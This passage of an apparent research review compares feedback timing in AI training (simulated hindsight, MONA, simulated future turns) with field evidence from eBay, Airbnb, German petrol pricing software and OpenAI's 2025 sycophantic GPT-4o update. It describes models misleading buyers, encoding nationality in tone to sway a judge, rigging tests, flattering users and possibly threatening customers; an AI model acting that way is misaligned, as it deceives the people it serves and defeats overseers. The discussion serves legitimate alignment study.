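| 3 weeks | 88% | 51% | 45% | 5.4 |
| 4 weeks | 94% | 41% | 38% | 4.6 |
| 8 weeks | 99.6% | 17% | 17% | 2.0 |

Only a wait of two or three weeks makes the false claim unprofitable. After one week, too few buyers know about the leak, and after four weeks, too many of them blame themselves.

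Simulated hindsight avoids this trade-off. If the platform sprays the jacket with a hose on the first day, it finds the leak before the merchant has sent any messages, and the expected fine is the full 12. MONA would remove the merchant's incentive to send misleading messages, because the messages would earn no credit for a better rating later. But an overseer who reads the listing and cannot test the jacket would probably approve of the false claim.

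The advantage reverses if the merchant chooses which jacket goes to the hose test, because training on the test result could then teach the merchant to send a specially waterproofed sample. An overseer who can check listings against the supplier's specifications doesn't need the test, and under MONA the merchant would gain nothing by rigging the test.

Simulated hindsight should therefore do better when the rater can't judge an answer on sight, the outcome is easy to simulate, and the model can't interfere with the simulation. MONA should do better when the overseer can recognise a good step but earlier steps can corrupt the final result. If the overseer can't recognise a good step and the model can corrupt the result, neither method is enough.

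The experiments on each method mostly leave out the problem that the other method addresses. In RLHS, the assistant does nothing between giving its advice and receiving its rating, so it can't influence the user further in that time. In MONA's environments, the overseers knew enough for their forecasts to guide the model, though they missed some things. Nobody has tested both methods on the same task, with an ignorant overseer and a model that can tamper.

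Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and argue that hindsight is riskier than forecasting for very capable models. Their evidence comes from the loan task, where they gave each summary to a model with fixed weights, let that model make the decision, and used its score as the approval instead of forecasting how useful the summary would be. The trained model never made the final decision, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed model responded to the tone.

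This shows that a model can learn to manipulate whatever produces the outcome, even a simulation. It doesn't show that better-informed judgement is harmful in general. The score in the loan task was flawed because it rewarded decisions based on nationality, whereas the outcome in the shopping task was what the user wanted. How much the developer can trust the measured outcome matters more than when it comes.

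### Rewards from simulated future turns

*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation is likely to continue over the next few turns and scores each response by the results. For example, a clarifying question may look less helpful than an immediate answer but lead to a better document five turns later.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to emotional support. Its simulator tracks a user's distress and understanding of the problem. For each candidate response, it plays the conversation forward and rewards the response for any improvement in the user's state. The trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 79.1 on the simulator's overall measure, compared with 75.4 for a version rewarded only for the change between adjacent turns.

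Bo and colleagues tried three horizons, and two turns worked best. They suggest that one turn misses delayed effects, while after three the user's state reflects later responses too much. This result came from the difficulty of assigning credit and involved no manipulation of the judge.

The simulator both trained and graded the model, so a high score could partly reflect the simulator's quirks. The model's lead over the best rival method shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5 when the simulated users' emotional patterns differed from those in training. But four human judges preferred the model's conversations to the rival's on most measures, which suggests some of the improvement was real.

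*MIMESIS* (2026) uses the simulated user both to reward the agent for the whole conversation and to coach it on single responses, with notes drawn from the user's simulated thoughts and reactions. The notes could make it easier to tell which response caused a bad ending. But in both methods, a model could still learn to exploit the simulated user, as the loan model exploited the fixed decision-maker.

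### Consequences that arrive weeks later

Training can also use consequences that build up over a long simulated period. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10 per cent short reduce these restaurants' orders by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies.

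Even strong models handled this badly without training. Nine models noted the link between short deliveries and falling orders in 21 per cent of 323 simulated quarters. In under 4 per cent of quarters, they noted the link and protected all their restaurant customers within three days of doing so.

Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from situations that stronger models had reached in four businesses. They tested it before and after training, with the same instructions, on a business it had not seen. After training, the model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25 to 8 per cent. It barely improved at recognising that empty shelves hide lost sales, so training mainly made its actions more consistent.

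Profit rose by about $1,500 per quarter, but the standard error was $1,100, so the true effect could be zero. The trained system still lost about $4,500 per quarter. It kept its promises to customers but stocked too little early on and had to buy emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price. Bansal and colleagues did not vary how late the consequences arrived, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from delayed consequences but does not isolate the effect of the delay.

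*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) tests delay directly in a simpler learner. It simulates a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options to suit the circumstances and learns from the reward. The researchers delayed every reward by 0, 7 or 14 days. The learning curve moved later by exactly the length of the delay, as expected from the result that a uniform delay leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With a 14-day delay, the program had not settled when the 60-day simulation ended.

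Outside simulations, developers often replace a late outcome with an early sign of it. *DMRL* (2026) describes advertising systems that do this, for example by predicting whether people will buy from what they do just after clicking on an advert. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a chat model on real users' "Love" reactions, partly because these correlate with users coming back. The researchers warn that the signal mainly captures a positive tone and should not be used alone. Whether users return to a chatbot is also a poor measure of the quality of its advice.

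*ReLiveGym* (2026) uses real outcomes. It replays past weeks to an agent and tells it after each day how its commitments turned out. The agent stores this information in its memory, but the model's weights don't change. None of these language-model experiments trained a model on consequences that took weeks to arrive in real time.

### Training for users' longer-term well-being

The effects that take longest to appear are those a chatbot has on its users over months or years. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training on immediate satisfaction misses these effects. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose when they began using AI, while their expertise gradually eroded. Each of the AI's answers might still have earned a good rating. Denton and colleagues also describe how an AI companion that always agrees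 could relieve loneliness now but make human relationships harder later. They accept that training methods are only one cause of such harms.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Its training would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, which researchers could measure with established questionnaires. Users would choose whether the assistant simply carried out requests, thought problems through with them or challenged them. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

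The case against immediate ratings is strong, especially after OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, but no training experiment yet supports using later outcomes instead. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that late, sparse outcomes make it hard to tell which answers helped. Training on them also carries the risk that MONA addresses. An assistant that talks to someone every day for six months can influence what that person regrets and counts as progress, so training it on a questionnaire at the end could reward it for changing the answers instead of improving the person's life.

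A developer might avoid this by using long-term outcomes to train the overseer instead of the assistant. Researchers could follow people who had received advice from human coaches, learn which kinds of advice helped, and use those findings to judge the assistant's answers one at a time. The assistant would then gain nothing from influencing how a user later answers a questionnaire. But the overseer's forecasts would be less accurate the more the two settings differed, and advice that helps when it comes from a trusted coach may not help when it comes from a chatbot.

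## Evidence from deployed systems: ratings, pricing software and chat assistants

Researchers have measured some of the results when companies changed how feedback works on services people already use. These cases involve real money and often last for months or years, but several things usually change at once. The evidence on ratings in this section comes from human traders. Hu and colleagues and Johnson discuss rating schemes for AI agents, but these are designs, without data on how agents in use responded to their ratings.

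### Sellers who punished bad reviews

On the online marketplace eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale. Until 2008, a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond to a bad one with another. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) examined eBay's records of electronics sales in which the buyer rated first. Sellers left negative or neutral feedback in 37 per cent of cases where the buyer had done so, but in only 0.04 per cent of cases where the buyer's feedback was positive.

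The threat of retaliation also delayed complaints. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) cites earlier research in which negative ratings became much more likely towards the end of the period for leaving feedback, when the seller had less chance to retaliate. That period once lasted 90 days, so a careless seller might not hear of a bad sale for months, if at all.

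In May 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers anything but positive feedback. Buyers could then complain promptly without risking a bad rating in return. A later change in ratings could therefore mean that sellers were behaving differently, or only that buyers were speaking more freely.

Klein and colleagues separated the two using a second set of ratings, which eBay had introduced a year earlier and left unchanged. Buyers gave one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only each seller's average over the past 12 months, and only after at least ten ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had marked them down. Buyers had little to fear from leaving these ratings before or after the change, so a rise in them after the change should reflect better service. The table shows the estimates from following individual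 sellers over time.

| Sellers | Average stars before | Change after May 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.706 | +0.058 |
| Below the median before the change | 4.591 | +0.090 |
| At or above the median | 4.814 | +0.032 |

An increase of 0.058 stars was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile of the old distribution to the 60th, because most sellers' averages were close together near the top of the scale.

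Ratings in the original feedback system at first moved in the opposite direction. For users who were mainly sellers, the share of positive ratings dropped by about 0.7 percentage points immediately after the change and then recovered. Klein and colleagues explain the drop as buyers reporting honestly on sales made under the old rules, so buyers' reporting changed before sellers' conduct did.

It's less clear how quickly conduct changed. Klein and colleagues found an increase of 0.041 stars, about 70 per cent of the full effect, when they looked only at March to October 2008. When they allowed for underlying trends, they estimated an increase of only 0.017 by the end of September and 0.059 after that. Inspecting the published 12-month averages can't settle this, because even an immediate improvement would take a year to show up fully in them.

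Hui and colleagues found a similar improvement in a measure that doesn't depend on stars, with disputes that buyers took to eBay falling by 17 per cent. But neither team had a comparable market without the new rule, and eBay made other changes at around the same time, including to how it displayed listings and to the discounts it gave large sellers. Klein and colleagues concluded that these changes probably did not cause the increase.

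### Better sellers or fewer bad ones

The two teams disagree about how the market improved. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left, even among those with poor ratings, and credit the improvement to sellers changing their behaviour. Hui and colleagues attribute between 49 and 77 per cent of it to poor sellers leaving or selling less.

A small example shows how their calculation works. Suppose a careful seller and a careless one each make 100 sales, and 2 per cent of the careful seller's customers and 10 per cent of the careless seller's have a bad experience, which makes 12 in total. After the rule changes, the careful seller makes 150 sales at the same rate of bad experiences, while the careless one makes 50 and its rate falls to 8 per cent. The total is now 3 plus 4, or 7. If the careless seller's rate had stayed at 10 per cent, the total would have been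 8, so four of the five fewer bad experiences came from sales moving to the careful seller and one from the careless seller improving.

Hui and colleagues argue that Klein and colleagues' sample, drawn a year before the change, contained too many established sellers, who were unlikely to leave. They also think that counting departures misses sellers who stay but sell less. When they applied their own method to Klein and colleagues' data, they still attributed 48 to 58 per cent of the improvement to departures and lost sales. Klein and colleagues had also checked whether sellers were selling less, using the number of star ratings each seller received, and found no significant change.

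Both accounts allow that some sellers may have improved. If the sellers were AI agents, it would matter a great deal how much of a rise in average quality came from agents learning from complaints and how much came from owners replacing the worst ones.

### Hiding reviews until both are in

In 2014, the home-rental platform Airbnb tested a different remedy for retaliation. It normally published each review as soon as it was submitted, so whoever wrote second could respond to the first. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) used a randomised experiment to compare this with a system that hid each review until the other side had written one too. If only one side wrote a review, it appeared two weeks after the guest checked out, according to *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, a university summary by Mantica.

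Delaying publication of the first review made the other party write the second one sooner. Guests became 39 per cent more likely to respond within a day of the host's review, and hosts became 74 per cent more likely to respond within a day of the guest's. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that people wanted to see what the other side had written.

The content changed only slightly:

- 73 per cent of guests' reviews gave five stars, compared with 74 per cent under the old system.
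- 14 per cent of guests' reviews contained negative text, compared with 13 per cent.
- Guests gave 31 per cent fewer one-star ratings, according to Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, a summary of an earlier version of the results.

The best and worst ratings both became rarer because some one-star ratings had been retaliation and some five-star ratings had returned a compliment. The average rating fell by only about 0.25 per cent, or roughly a hundredth of a star. Mantica adds that the more negative reviews came from people who would have written a review under either system.

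These are changes in reporting. When Fradkin and colleagues looked at conduct, they found no reduction in adverse selection, meaning that weaker hosts did not lose business to better ones. Ratings changed so little that hosts had little new reason to behave differently.

| | eBay, 2008 | Airbnb, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same sellers before and after | Groups assigned at random |
| Change in reporting | A brief drop in positive feedback | Faster reviews, slightly less praise, less retaliation |
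| Change in conduct | Higher star ratings and fewer disputes | None detected |

Airbnb's experiment has the better comparison, but it was too short to show where hosts' behaviour would settle. It covered about five weeks of stays, and the control group ended when Airbnb introduced the new system across the whole site in July 2014. If hosts needed as long to adjust as some of the eBay estimates suggest, the experiment would have missed most of their response.

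### Petrol stations that react within hours

Feedback in the German petrol market is fast and accurate, because a public transparency scheme makes stations' prices available and a station can quickly see when a rival undercuts it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened there after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) didn't know which stations used the pricing software, so they inferred this from pricing behaviour. They looked for sudden breaks in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of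 2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

Stations that adopted might differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may help pay for new technology. This method works only if brands that encouraged adoption didn't also do something else that raised margins at about the same time.

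| Stations | Change in profit margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up about 15% |
| Adopters without a local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, some of which adopted | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted | Up almost 40%, relative to markets with no adopters |

An earlier version listed under Assad's name reported increases of 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The pattern was the same in both versions, so it is more certain than the sizes of the increases. It also counts against the harmless explanation that the software had only become better at predicting demand, since that should have benefited a station without competitors too.

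Fast reactions could explain why competition weakened, since a station gains from undercutting only until its rival responds. In markets where every station adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative than the faster response to cuts, which is partly a result of using response speed to identify adoption.

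However, margins did not rise as soon as stations began reacting faster. Frick describes the increase that Assad and colleagues found as gradual, over a couple of years, and interprets it as a learning curve. At one price change an hour, two years allows about 17,500 changes, far fewer than the million that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed and about a third of the 50,000 in Frick's own simulations. The commercial software had an advantage, because it trained on past prices and sales before setting any prices. Frick's comparison also assumes that the stations learned much as the simulated firms did, but the developers disclose little about how their software works.

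Another possibility is that competing stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov note that a shared supplier could pass information between stations or coordinate their prices. Their data don't identify each station's supplier. This is the problem of one model acting under many names, and it could raise margins even if no program had learned to punish a rival. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

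### The ChatGPT update that users liked at first

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained publicly on 2 May that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also judged that users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

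OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process.

The small comparison and the thumbs-up ratings both relied on users' early reactions, so the behaviour that the training had wrongly rewarded could also pass the comparison. Immediate ratings hid the same kind of problem in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

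The update changed too many things at once for the episode to prove that fast feedback makes chat assistants flatter people. OpenAI could have trained two versions that differed only in whether they used the thumbs ratings, but this would have shown the effect of adding the ratings, not of their speed. A third version, trained on the same users' ratings of the same answers a week later, would come closer to testing speed. It would still combine delay with better knowledge, because some users would have learned more during the week.

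The correction wasn't especially slow, either. Users complained publicly within days, long before most of them could have known how the model's advice turned out. By then they could see a pattern across many answers, which a rating of one answer doesn't capture. Complaints are also an imperfect guide. Anderson and colleagues note that users objected when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold.

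Some effects on users would take longer to notice. Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but were no better off for it, and in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on them. OpenAI probably would not have found either problem in a short test of which version users preferred.

### What simulations leave out, and what a field trial could add

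The eBay records show that people decide whether and when to complain, a choice that most of the simulations leave out. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, a formula set the chance that a misled buyer would complain. On eBay, sellers could lower that chance by threatening retaliation, and buyers responded by delaying their complaints. An AI merchant that could rate its customers, or refuse to serve them again, might learn to make similar threats, which would make its feedback slower and less accurate.

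Field data also give a sense of real timescales, but they don't isolate the effect of delay, because none of these companies changed only the delay. eBay let complaints come sooner but also made them safer. Airbnb changed what the second reviewer knew, and the German stations began reacting faster just as they handed their pricing to new software.

A platform for AI agents could run a cleaner trial by publishing the same ratings after one day in some markets and after sixty days in others, chosen at random. It would need to assign whole markets, because agents that compete for the same buyers affect each other's sales. It would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on the ratings, such as test purchases.

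If the delay affected conduct as much as eBay's rule appears to have done, a standard calculation suggests the trial would need only about 170 independent sellers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Assigning whole markets to each group would raise that number, and the trial would have to run for many months after the first delayed ratings arrived. But the platform could log every change to an agent's model, prompt and memory to tell whether agents had changed their behaviour or owners had replaced them, a question on which the two eBay studies still disagree.
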